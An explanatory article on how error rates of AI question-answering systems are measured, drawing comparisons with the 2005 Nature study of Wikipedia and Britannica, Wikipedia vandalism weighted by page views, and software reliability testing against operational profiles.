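# Measuring the error rate of AI systems that produce answers on demand

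## What an error rate means when answers are made on demand

The error rate of an AI question-answering system is the proportion of its output that is false. Developers publish error rates when they release a model, sellers advertise them, and researchers, journalists and public bodies measure them independently when they check a product. Most of these systems are chatbots and search assistants that run on large language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and then write a reply one fragment at a time. Two error rates for the same system can differ by a factor of ten or more, even when both are measured correctly, because the rate depends on which questions the evaluator asks and what the evaluator counts as one error.

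Reference works are older than chatbots, and their error rates are easier to measure. The text of a printed encyclopaedia is the same for every reader, so an editor can estimate its error rate by sending a sample of articles to specialists and counting the mistakes. A chatbot has no fixed set of sentences to sample, because it composes each answer in response to a prompt. The prompt is everything the system receives before it answers: the question, any earlier turns of the conversation, and instructions from the user or from the company that runs the service. Rewording the question can change the answer, and so can an instruction that the user never sees.

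The same prompt can produce different answers on different occasions. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text (a token), and the software normally picks among them partly at random. Operators can switch this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, but some variation remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which one model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The article traces the variation to server load. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes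 how the results are rounded, which occasionally changes the word the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are true despite their different wording. Answers can also vary and all be wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew, and received three different wrong dates. They also asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the correct answer is 1.

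An evaluator therefore needs an error probability for each prompt x, written e(x), which is the chance over repeated runs that the system's answer contains a falsehood. Judging from only ten trials, e(x) was near 1 for the letter-counting prompt, although the answers varied. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, similarly splits the score on each question into an average over repeated runs and a random remainder. If a correct answer scores 1 and a false one 0, that average is 1 − e(x). The remainder can be large enough to matter for published scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, cites earlier experiments in which accuracy varied by a few points between repeated runs at nominally fixed settings. The variation was greatest for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, where an early divergence can grow.

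### Three rates for one system

Nobody can publish e(x) for every prompt, so an evaluator has to reduce many values to one number. The simplest such number is the test-set rate, which is the plain average, (1/n) Σ e(xᵢ), over n prompts that the evaluator chooses or writes. The user-weighted rate is Σ P(x) e(x), where P(x) is the share of all users' prompts that are x, so a question that a million people ask counts a million times as much as one that a single person asks. Software engineers call P the operational profile. The worst-case rate is max e(x), the highest error probability over the allowed prompts. The evaluator must state in advance which prompts are allowed, because without a limit somebody can always devise a prompt that forces a falsehood.

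In practice, evaluators estimate both the test-set rate and the user-weighted rate from samples, but the prompts come from different sources. An evaluator may write 500 difficult questions for the first or draw 500 at random from a service's logs for the second, then calculate the rate in the same way. Finding a worst case requires a search, in which the evaluator uses each failure to look for a worse one.

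Suppose a chatbot receives three kinds of question, and e(x) is the same for every prompt of a given kind. Routine questions make up nearly all the traffic. A few questions concern obscure facts. A very few are baited, meaning they contain a false premise or are intended to elicit a false statement.

| Kind of question | Share of traffic | Error probability | False answers per million questions |
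|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 96% | 1% | 9,600 |
| Obscure | 3.9% | 20% | 7,800 |
| Baited | 0.1% | 60% | 600 |

The system gives 18,000 false answers per million questions, a user-weighted error rate of 1.8%. An evaluator whose test has equal numbers of each kind of question will report (1 + 20 + 60) / 3 = 27%. A red team, a group of testers who try to make the system fail, will find the baited questions and report 60%. All three rates are correct for the same system on the same day, and they differ because each is measured on a different mix of questions.

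The worst-case and user-weighted rates also respond differently to changes. If the developer eliminated every error on baited questions, the worst-case rate would fall from 60% to 20%, but the user-weighted rate would fall only from 1.8% to 1.74%. If the chatbot's customers were local historians, and half their questions were obscure and half routine, the user-weighted rate would be 10.5% with the same software. Kalai and colleagues build this dependence on users into their definition of the error rate, a sum over prompts weighted by a "prompt distribution", so a model has no error rate until someone specifies who its users are and what they ask.

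A deployment claim, a public statement about how often a system in use will be wrong, is therefore a claim about the user-weighted rate unless otherwise specified. Test-set results often cannot support such a claim, as developers sometimes acknowledge. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that error rates on a deliberately hard set of conversations "are not representative of average production traffic". That test concerned forbidden content, but the same reasoning applies to falsehoods.

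Even without a claim about users, a test-set score can either describe accuracy on the exact questions in the set or estimate accuracy on a larger population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Inferring generalized accuracy from benchmark accuracy requires assumptions. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), these include that the test items are independent of the model, which rules out training on them, and that there are enough items.

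An average also hides how e(x) varies from prompt to prompt. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, gives an example from two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the questions varied a good deal in difficulty, but the models were fairly consistent on any one question. On problems about whether an argument is logically valid, the questions were more alike and the models were less consistent on each one. Although the averages match, the question with the highest e(x) is probably one of the table problems. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for NIST, Keller, Steed and Bergman list how to tell worst-case performance from average reliability as an open problem.

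### What the errors are counted per

If a system gives one long answer that makes ten factual claims, one of them false, its error rate is 10% per claim but 100% per answer, because its only answer contains a false claim. A published percentage means little without its denominator, the unit being counted. The e(x) defined above counts answers.

The longer an answer is, the more the error rate per answer exceeds the error rate per claim. If each claim has a probability q of being false, independently of the others, an answer with k claims contains at least one falsehood with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q at 1%, that gives 9.6% for ten claims and 39% for fifty. If a system starts writing longer answers, the share of answers containing a falsehood can therefore rise even as the share of false claims falls.

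In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems that retrieve passages of law and pass them to a language model, on questions that included 149 about the European Union's data protection regulation. They marked a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or failed to support it. One system, which paired keyword search with GPT-5, averaged about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers would contain one. The measured rate is somewhat lower, as one would expect if hallucinated claims tend to occur in the same answers, and half of the 30 flawed answers contained two or more.

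A second system in the study, with a different search method and the model Mixtral-8x7B, wrote only six claims per answer. It hallucinated in 4.7% of claims and 21.5% of answers. Its error rate per answer was about the same as the GPT-5 system's, but its rate per claim was three times as high. The rate per claim matters more to somebody who looks up one fact in a long answer, while the rate per answer matters more to a lawyer who means to file the whole text. The rate also depends on what counts as an error. When Das and colleagues counted only claims that the evidence contradicted, the GPT-5 system's rate per answer fell from 20.1% to 10.7%.

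Errors can also be counted per conversation, a larger unit than the answer. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), annotators found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 answers. The answers came from 400 dialogues of two exchanges each, and 40.8% of the dialogues contained at least one hallucination.

The improvement a company reports also depends on the denominator. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. The two figures can differ because an answer that goes from three false claims to two still counts as wrong. Both percentages are relative, so they don't show how often GPT-5.4 was wrong, and prompts where users had already flagged errors don't represent ordinary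 use.

### Declining to answer

A system can also avoid error by not answering. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" never errs, but nobody would want it. Declining only some questions is common and useful. If the chatbot in the three-group example declined every obscure or baited question, its false answers would drop from 1.8% of all prompts to 0.96%, but 4% of prompts would go unanswered. Whether that is an improvement depends on what users would have done with a wrong answer and how much they needed a right one.

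Any report of an error rate should therefore also give the share of prompts that the system declined. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives both figures for a multilingual test of factual knowledge. The model answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly, the lowest rate of the models compared, and 55.2% of its answers were "Unsure". If the rest were all correct, the model attempted about 45% of the questions, and its error rate was 27% on those, compared with 12% on all questions.

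*MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that keep a patient's history, defines the hallucination rate more unusually, as the share of incorrect responses in which the system answered instead of refusing. A system that gets 10 questions in 100 wrong and never refuses has a hallucination rate of 100%. A system that fails on 40, refusing 20 and inventing answers to 20, has a rate of 50%, though it invented twice as many answers. The measure shows what a system does when it cannot answer correctly. A buyer who took it for the chance of a false answer would wrongly choose the second system, which gives more false answers.

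Ordinary scoring discourages abstention because it gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A system that is right with probability p then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the system is more than 90% sure.

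### Sampling error

Evaluators check a limited number of outputs, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different result. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. If a share p of n independently drawn outputs is false, the interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Over many repetitions with fresh samples, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true rate. An evaluator who finds 18 false answers in 1,000 would report 1.8%, with an interval from about 1.0% to 2.6%. Many evaluators omit the interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 papers on benchmarks reported any statistics.

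The formula works badly when the sample is small or errors are rare. With 2 false answers in 100, it gives an interval that extends below zero. With no false answers, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the system is certain to be perfect. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small tests with known true rates and found that, at 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0 and 100%. For 2 errors in 100, the Wilson interval runs from about 0.6% to 7%. Miller recommends the standard formula, but the disagreement is narrow, because Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands of questions.

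The formula also assumes that outputs are independent. Ten claims from one answer are not independent, and neither are several questions about one passage of text. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for shared passages made the margin of error three times as wide. Asking the same question repeatedly helps only to a limited extent for a similar reason. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, running each question twice instead of once removes a third of the variance in the average. No number of runs can remove more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. New prompts therefore usually improve an estimate of the average more than new runs do, but an evaluator who wants e(x) for one dangerous prompt has to repeat that prompt.

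An error rate can have a narrow interval and still mislead if the test asked the wrong questions. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that larger test sets and better estimators make the estimate more precise for questions like those in the test, but don't establish whether the result holds in use. The interval also doesn't account for mistakes by the grader, the person or model that judges whether an answer is false. These mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose a grader catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. If the system's real error rate is 1.8%, the grader will report about 3.4%, and more than half of the answers it flags will be correct. Arawjo's remedy is to have people label a subset of the outputs, use those labels to estimate the automatic grader's bias, and correct the result.

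An evaluator who finds no errors can still calculate an upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% confidence bound of approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 outputs contain no errors, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 outputs without an error. The bound holds only for the mix of prompts that the evaluator sampled, which may not include rare kinds of prompts. In the three-group example, a random draw of 1,000 user prompts has a 37% chance of containing no baited question.

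## Counting errors in Wikipedia and Britannica

Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica store their articles, so an evaluator who finds an error in one has found an error that other readers saw too. The best-known count of their errors appeared in the science journal Nature in December 2005, in Jim Giles's news article *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*. Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, was then four years old and under criticism for several embarrassing falsehoods. Britannica relied on paid editors and expert contributors.

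Wikipedia's *External peer review/Nature December 2005*, a page where volunteers followed up the study, reproduces a message from the journal about how it chose the topics. Each reporter listed 10 to 15 scientific terms from their own field without looking at either encyclopaedia. The reporters then dropped terms that Britannica lacked or whose two entries differed vastly in length. Nature sent 50 pairs of entries to specialists, one pair to each, without telling them which encyclopaedia each entry came from. It asked them to look for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements. Nature's news staff turned the 42 usable reviews into scores, ignoring most complaints about phrasing and any omission that they thought a general reader would not miss.

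The reviewers counted 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, an average of 3.9 and 2.9 per article. Only eight, four in each encyclopaedia, were serious, such as misinterpretations of important concepts.

Michael Gordin, a historian of science, found 19 errors in Wikipedia's entry on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev and 8 in Britannica's, which accounts for 11 of the 39 errors separating the two totals. Nature gave no margin of error, but the volunteers' page lists the scores for every pair, which is enough to calculate one. Wikipedia averaged 0.93 more errors per article, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 1.8. Without the Mendeleev pair, the gap falls to 0.68 and the interval includes zero. Britannica was probably more accurate on topics like these, but 42 pairs are too few to show by how much.

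### Britannica's objections and Nature's reply

In March 2006 Britannica's publisher called for a full retraction. Its 20-page rebuttal, *Fatally Flawed* (2006), objected to several of the texts that Nature had sent to reviewers. The entries on Dolly the sheep, Stephen Wolfram and Bjørn Lomborg came from Britannica's yearbooks, and the one on ethanol from an encyclopaedia for students. The reviewer of "lipid" received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article and complained of omissions that, according to Britannica, later sections covered. For the aldol reaction, Nature had joined passages from two articles with a linking clause of its own.

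In its first reply, Nature (2006) said it had set out to compare two websites, and that Britannica's site returned yearbook and student articles in searches for those topics. It had also used excerpts from both encyclopaedias. In a longer reply, Nature conceded that the aldol text may have confused the reviewer, but pointed out that two of the four faults found there were plain errors of fact.

The publisher also complained that many of the "errors" were opinions or the reviewers' own mistakes. One reviewer wanted a chemical equation in the article on the Haber process, which Britannica's editors had chosen to describe in words. Another said Britannica should have spelled an Italian town's name "Crotona" instead of "Crotone", the form preferred by the US Board on Geographic Names. Nature acknowledged that it had not checked its reviewers' assertions. Gordin marked Wikipedia wrong for calling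 Mendeleev the 14th child in his family instead of the 13th, but his own book on Mendeleev also said 14th, which he blamed on a typographical error. Britannica had said 17th, and its publisher replied that scholars disagree over whether Mendeleev was the 13th or 14th surviving child. Nature answered that 17th was wrong in either case.

Nature's general defence was that the reviewers did not know which text was which, so their mistakes would have affected both encyclopaedias equally. This defends the comparison better than it defends the error rates. Britannica's publisher disputed about 60 of the 123 errors attributed to it. If the publisher was right about all of them, Britannica had 1.5 errors per article instead of 2.9. Wikipedia's volunteers mostly worked on correcting the errors listed for Wikipedia, so nobody contested that list as thoroughly. If the reviewers were also wrong about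 the same share of Wikipedia's errors, its total falls to about 83, which is still about 1.3 times Britannica's. If they made the same number of mistakes about each encyclopaedia, Wikipedia's total falls only to about 102, and the ratio rises to 1.6. The journalists who had earlier cut and joined the texts also knew where each had come from, and blinding the reviewers had no effect on the journalists' choices.

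The two sides also disagreed about how to describe the totals. Nature had written that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica, because Wikipedia's four errors per article is not far from Britannica's three. Britannica's publisher objected that Wikipedia had a third more errors, which is also correct. Nature refused to retract the article. It had given Britannica every comment it counted as an error, but withheld the full reviews because almost all the reviewers wanted to remain anonymous.

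### How the choice of measure changed the result

The same 42 reviews favour different encyclopaedias depending on the measure. The counts of winning pairs and flawless articles below come from *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. The rates per 1,000 words use word counts the volunteers made after the study.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Britannica |
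|---|---|---|
| Errors of all kinds per article | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Serious errors in 42 articles | 4 | 4 |
| Pairs in which it had fewer errors (10 were tied) | 10 | 22 |
| Articles with no errors | 4 | 2 |
| Errors of all kinds per 1,000 words | 3.6 | 5.4 |

The last row is the least reliable. The volunteers counted 45,254 words in Wikipedia's entries and 22,733 in Britannica's, but Nature had chosen entries of about the same length, so the volunteers probably counted different texts from the ones the reviewers read. A rate per word also depends on how much of the article is counted. The three faults in "lipid" amount to 8.6 per 1,000 words of the introduction, but 0.5 per 1,000 words of the full article. The volunteers noted on their page that a rate per word suits omissions especially badly, because leaving out something important is less excusable in a long article, yet the article's length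 makes the rate look lower.

Choosing different topics and defining error more narrowly can change the result even more. For *Can History Be Open Source?* (2006), the historian Roy Rosenzweig read 25 Wikipedia biographies of figures from American history and found clear factual errors in 4 of them, or 16%. Nature's reviewers had found at least one fault in 38 of 42 Wikipedia entries, or 90%. Wikipedia may have been better at biography than at science, but Rosenzweig also counted only clear factual errors. He thought Wikipedia's broad historical essays were much worse than its biographies, mainly because of what they left out. Its essay on the United States between the wars, for example, did not mention the Harlem Renaissance or women's suffrage. He would have recorded many more faults if he had reviewed those essays under Nature's rules.

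### Weighting damage by page views

All these measures give an obscure article the same weight as a popular one. *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) instead estimated how often a page was damaged, by vandalism or otherwise, when a reader opened it. This is close to a user-weighted rate, with page views in place of prompts.

The server logs for earlier years no longer existed, so they had to reconstruct the number of views. They had a log of every tenth request to Wikipedia's servers from 12 April to 11 May 2007, and the complete edit history of its articles up to the end of October 2006. For an article X at an earlier time t, they scaled the viewing rate from the 2007 log:

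r(X, t) = r(X, now) × R(t)/R(now) × Z(now)/Z(t)

Here R is Wikipedia's total views per day, and Z is its number of articles. The first ratio adjusts for Wikipedia's smaller readership in the past, and the second for the smaller number of articles that shared it. Suppose an article had 1,000 views a day in April 2007, when Wikipedia had 104 million daily views and 1.75 million articles. In June 2004 Wikipedia had about 5 million daily views and 284,000 articles, so the formula gives the article 298 views a day. The method assumes that articles keep roughly the same relative popularity, which is reasonable for the site as a whole but not for an article about an event that was briefly in the news.

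Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people view a Wikipedia article and how often they edit it, so the edit history is a poor substitute for view counts. The article "Message" was the top Google result for that word, but people edited it only once every 19 days on average. When a vandal deleted its whole text in January 2006, it stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views.

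They counted a version as damaged if a later editor had undone it by restoring an earlier version exactly, with a comment or a software tool that indicated a repair. Three people checked this rule on 676 undone versions. Of the versions that the rule marked as damaged, 77% were actually damaged, and the rule found 62% of all the damaged versions.

By this rule, about 5% of the 57.6 million versions in the study were damaged. Of an estimated 51 billion views, 188 million showed a damaged page, a probability of 0.0037, or about 1 in 270. Allowing for the rule's mistakes would raise this to about 0.0046, if the damage it missed was as widely read as the damage it found. The share of views was much smaller than the share of versions because editors repaired most damage quickly, with 42% of incidents ending within one estimated view. Fewer than 1% of incidents went beyond 1,000 views, but they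 account for at least 14% of all damaged views.

The probability also varied widely between months and between pages. In October 2006, the last month of the study, it was 0.0067. That month, vandals repeatedly attacked the article "Wiki", and more than 10% of its 3.1 million views showed a damaged version.

These figures measure damage, not the chance that a Wikipedia page contained an error, which for science entries was close to 90% by Nature's count. Damage included obscenities, nonsense and deleted text, and only 20% of the incidents that the judges classified involved false information. An honest mistake, such as the wrong number of Mendeleev's siblings, counted only if somebody undid it as if it were vandalism.

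### Rechecking and correcting a stored text

Britannica's publisher could contest each error Nature reported because the articles still existed. Wikipedia's volunteers had more difficulty because, although its software keeps every version of every article, they could not establish exactly which versions the reviewers had read. Chatbot evaluators can avoid this problem by saving each prompt and answer so that a second team can grade the same text. If the second team sends the prompts again, it will receive new answers, possibly from a model the developer has since changed. Any difference between the two teams' results could then come from the answers as well as the grading.

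Priedhorsky and colleagues could also find an error first and work out its audience years later, because everyone who opened a page between two edits saw the same words. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader. An evaluator can still find out afterwards how many people asked a question, but has to multiply that number by an error probability, e(x), estimated from repeated runs. If a million people send a prompt with an e(x) of 2%, about 20,000 of them will receive a falsehood. The falsehoods may differ, and only someone with a record of the answers could identify the users who received them. If a company stores one answer and shows it to everyone who asks the same question, the audience for an error in that answer can be counted as it was for Wikipedia.

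The two kinds of system differ most in how they are corrected. The Signpost's *Errors identified by Nature reportedly all fixed* (2006) reports that volunteers finished correcting the 38 faulty Wikipedia articles on 25 January 2006, 42 days after Nature published its results. They had fixed at least 15 of the errors before Nature released the list. Britannica also made corrections, although its spokesman admitted that it had already known about some of the errors, according to The Signpost's *Britannica responds to Nature* (2006). After each correction, everyone who opened the page received the new text, unless a later editor changed it.

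Even in an encyclopaedia, a correction reaches only the readers of the corrected page. Rosenzweig found that Wikipedia's article on the landscape designer Andrew Jackson Downing dated the design of Central Park to 1853, while its article on Calvert Vaux, one of the park's designers, correctly gave 1858. A chatbot can likewise give conflicting answers to any two wordings of a question. A user who points out a mistake may get a better answer in that conversation, but has no shared page to correct for everybody else.

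The developer can retrain the model, change its standing instructions or correct a document that the system looks up. Retraining or changing the instructions can alter the error probability of many prompts, and may raise it for some while lowering it for others. Correcting a document is the closest equivalent to editing an encyclopaedia, but the model still has to report the document accurately. The legal AI systems that Das and colleagues tested made unsupported claims even when given passages of law.

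A Wikipedia editor can check a correction by reading the page, but the developer of an AI system has to measure again before saying that a particular mistake is gone. Even if the system makes no errors in 300 runs on randomly drawn wordings of the question, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 1%.

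## Testing software against its expected use

Long before chatbots, software engineers distinguished faults, which are mistakes in the code, from failures, which are occasions when the program does the wrong thing. A conventional program contains the same faults for every user, but a fault causes a failure only when some input triggers it. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that such a program is either right or wrong on any given input, and that its failures look random because its inputs arrive unpredictably. Two customers who use identical software on different inputs can therefore have very different failure rates.

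The number of faults is a poor guide to either customer's failure rate. In nine large IBM products that E. N. Adams studied in 1984, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

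### Drawing tests from the operational profile

If the failure rate depends on use, testers need the operational profile, a record of how often each kind of input occurs. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) presented a systematic way to work one out. Testers then choose test cases in proportion to it. *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering (SRE) Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) illustrates this with Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. The table condenses Musa's list of eleven operations and shows how a purely proportional test would divide 1,000 cases.

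| Operation | Share of use | Test cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding voice calls (five kinds) | 74% | 740 |
| Forwarding fax calls | 15% | 150 |
| Entering a phone number | 10% | 100 |
| Auditing the number database | 0.9% | 9 |
| Adding or deleting a subscriber | 0.1% | 1 |
| Recovering from a hardware failure | 0.0001% | 0.001 |

Suppose that 2% of fax calls fail and everything else works. The test will find about three failures in 1,000 cases, or 0.3%, which is also the failure rate across all subscribers. A subscriber who receives only faxes will see 2% of calls fail. If tests are allocated strictly in proportion to use, testers would need a million cases to expect one recovery from a hardware failure (last row). Musa therefore also considers how critical each operation is when he allocates tests.

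Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, turned this into a rule for when to stop testing. The developer and the customer first agree on what counts as a failure, on the profile and on a target failure rate. Testers then run cases drawn from the profile and record the running time between failures. They stop when a statistical model shows, at the chosen level of confidence, that the software has reached the target. In their worked example, the software had failed 98 times in 11 hours of processor time, with faults corrected along the way. The estimated current rate was 0.85 failures an hour, with a 95% upper limit of 1.47. The target was 0.05, so testing had to continue.

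Zhao calls this "acceptance testing", in which testers treat the system as if it were already in service. Zhao contrasts it with "debug testing", in which testers pick difficult or suspicious inputs to find faults, as a red team does.

### When use changes after testing

A failure rate measured under one usage profile may not hold under another. Wohlin (1995), in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, expected the measured rate to be too low after usage changes, because testers will have removed more faults from the parts that were heavily used than from the parts users are moving into. In his invented example, a telephone system had met its requirement of 50 time units between failures, with an estimated eight faults left. When he simulated a new mix of services, the first six failures came at intervals of 1 to 30 units.

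Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculated how much worse things could get. He began with a program whose use stays the same and whose testers correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure. Take one fault that makes a random test fail with probability λ. It can cause a failure on test T + 1 only if it caused none in the first T tests, since otherwise the testers would have removed it. The probability of this is

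λ(1 − λ)ᵀ

A fault with a large λ is almost certainly gone by then, and one with a small λ rarely causes a failure. The expression is greatest in between, at λ = 1/(T + 1), where it is slightly less than 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. After 1,000 tests, the worst possible fault has a λ of about 0.001 and contributes about 0.00037. A fault with a λ of 0.1 contributes almost nothing, and one with a λ of 0.00001 contributes about 0.00001.

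This limit includes the chance that testing has already removed the fault. If somebody knew that the worst fault had survived, its failure probability would still be 0.001 per test. Bishop's limit also differs from the rule of three, which gives a confidence bound after a run of tests without failures.

For N faults, the limits add up to N/(eT), even in the worst case, where no two faults cause a failure on the same test. One of Bishop's trial programs, which decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor, had 12 known faults. After 10,000 tests, the limit on its failure probability is 12/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 1 in 2,300. Calculating this limit requires an estimate of N, but not of how often each fault causes failures. The result also assumes that removing one fault doesn't change the failure rates of the others.

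To allow for a change of use, Bishop divided the program into segments of code and compared how often each one runs. Let q(j) be the number of times segment j runs per test, q′(j) the number of times it runs per use afterwards, L(j) its length in lines, and L the length of the whole program. The bound is then multiplied by

S = Σ [L(j)/L] × [q′(j)/q(j)]

which is the average change in running rate, weighted by length. His example has three segments of ten lines each. An opening segment always runs, and the program then goes down either branch A or branch B.

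| Segment | Tested 99 to 1, then used evenly | Tested evenly, then used 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Branch A | 0.5 ÷ 0.99 = 0.51 | 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98 |
| Branch B | 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50 | 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 |
| Average, S | 17.2 | 1 |

Lopsided testing leaves branch B almost untested, so the bound becomes about 17 times as large when half the users start using that branch. With three faults and 1,000 tests, it would rise from 0.11% to 1.9%. After even testing, the bound doesn't change when use shifts from branch B to branch A, because the greater use of A exactly offsets the smaller use of B. The factor of 17 is an average over the possible locations of the faults. If all of them were in branch B, the factor would be 50.

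Bishop calls a test "fair" when it exercises each branch in proportion to the amount of code that can be reached only through that branch. In principle, a change in how the software is used then cannot raise the bound, but loops, shared subroutines and decisions that depend on one another usually make a perfectly fair test impossible. Bishop recommends keeping realistic testing and adding extra tests of the least-used code.

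The rescaling also assumes that each fault lies in a single segment, that every line is equally likely to contain one, and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its segment runs. Bishop admitted that the last assumption was "open to challenge". For example, a line that divides by a number entered by the user fails only when the number is zero, so if users enter more zeros, failures will increase even though the line runs no more often. He argued that some departures from his assumptions would make little difference and that others would make the bound too cautious, but he thought the question needed more work.

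He checked the method on two programs with known faults. Testing the reactor program on mostly central input values and then using it on evenly spread ones gave a predicted factor of 115. Testing it on evenly spread values first gave factors of no more than 1.21 for the other two patterns of use he tried. He also measured how often each of the 12 faults caused a failure under each pattern, and used this to calculate how a switch would change the whole program's failure probability. Switching from central to evenly spread values greatly increased that probability, but it stayed below the rescaled bound. The results for an antenna-design program from the European Space Agency, with 28 known faults, also agreed with the theory. Two programs are a small sample, but they show that changing the pattern of use can have a very large effect.

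### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Even when use stays the same, some targets are too strict to verify by testing. Critical systems on civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is not excessive, since at exactly that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

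The best result a test can produce is t₀ hours without failure. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of a further t hours without failure is then t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. Such an observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore has to watch a billion hours without failure first, which takes about 114,000 years. An observer who starts with strong confidence can run a shorter test, but most of the final confidence then comes from the initial belief. Someone who runs the software for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe that beforehand.

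Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by asking how long testers would wait for a single failure. If the requirement is a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. This is partly because flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second and must handle all of them correctly. The wait would be only 1.3 years for a system that received one input a day in use and that testers could run ten times a second.

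Finding and fixing faults does not shorten testing enough, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs and found that finding the last fault that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

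Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and to use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every programmer.

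Extremely reliable software could exist, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that its makers could not know they had achieved it until it had been in service for a very long time. They cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check a rate that low, and they can check chatbot error rates of a few per cent more easily still. For much rarer failures, developers of language models have to rely on forecasts as well as counts.

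### Applying these methods to language models

Bishop's rescaling does not work for language models, because their errors do not lie in separate segments of code. A language model runs almost the same code for every prompt, and its answers depend on billions of learned numbers, called weights, acting together. Every ratio q′(j)/q(j) would therefore be close to 1, and the formula would predict almost the same error rate for any group of users. But the error rate of the imaginary chatbot described earlier rose from 1.8% to 10.5% when local historians became its users. The simpler bound, N/(eT), also fails, because nobody can count a model's faults, and retraining it to correct one answer may change many others.

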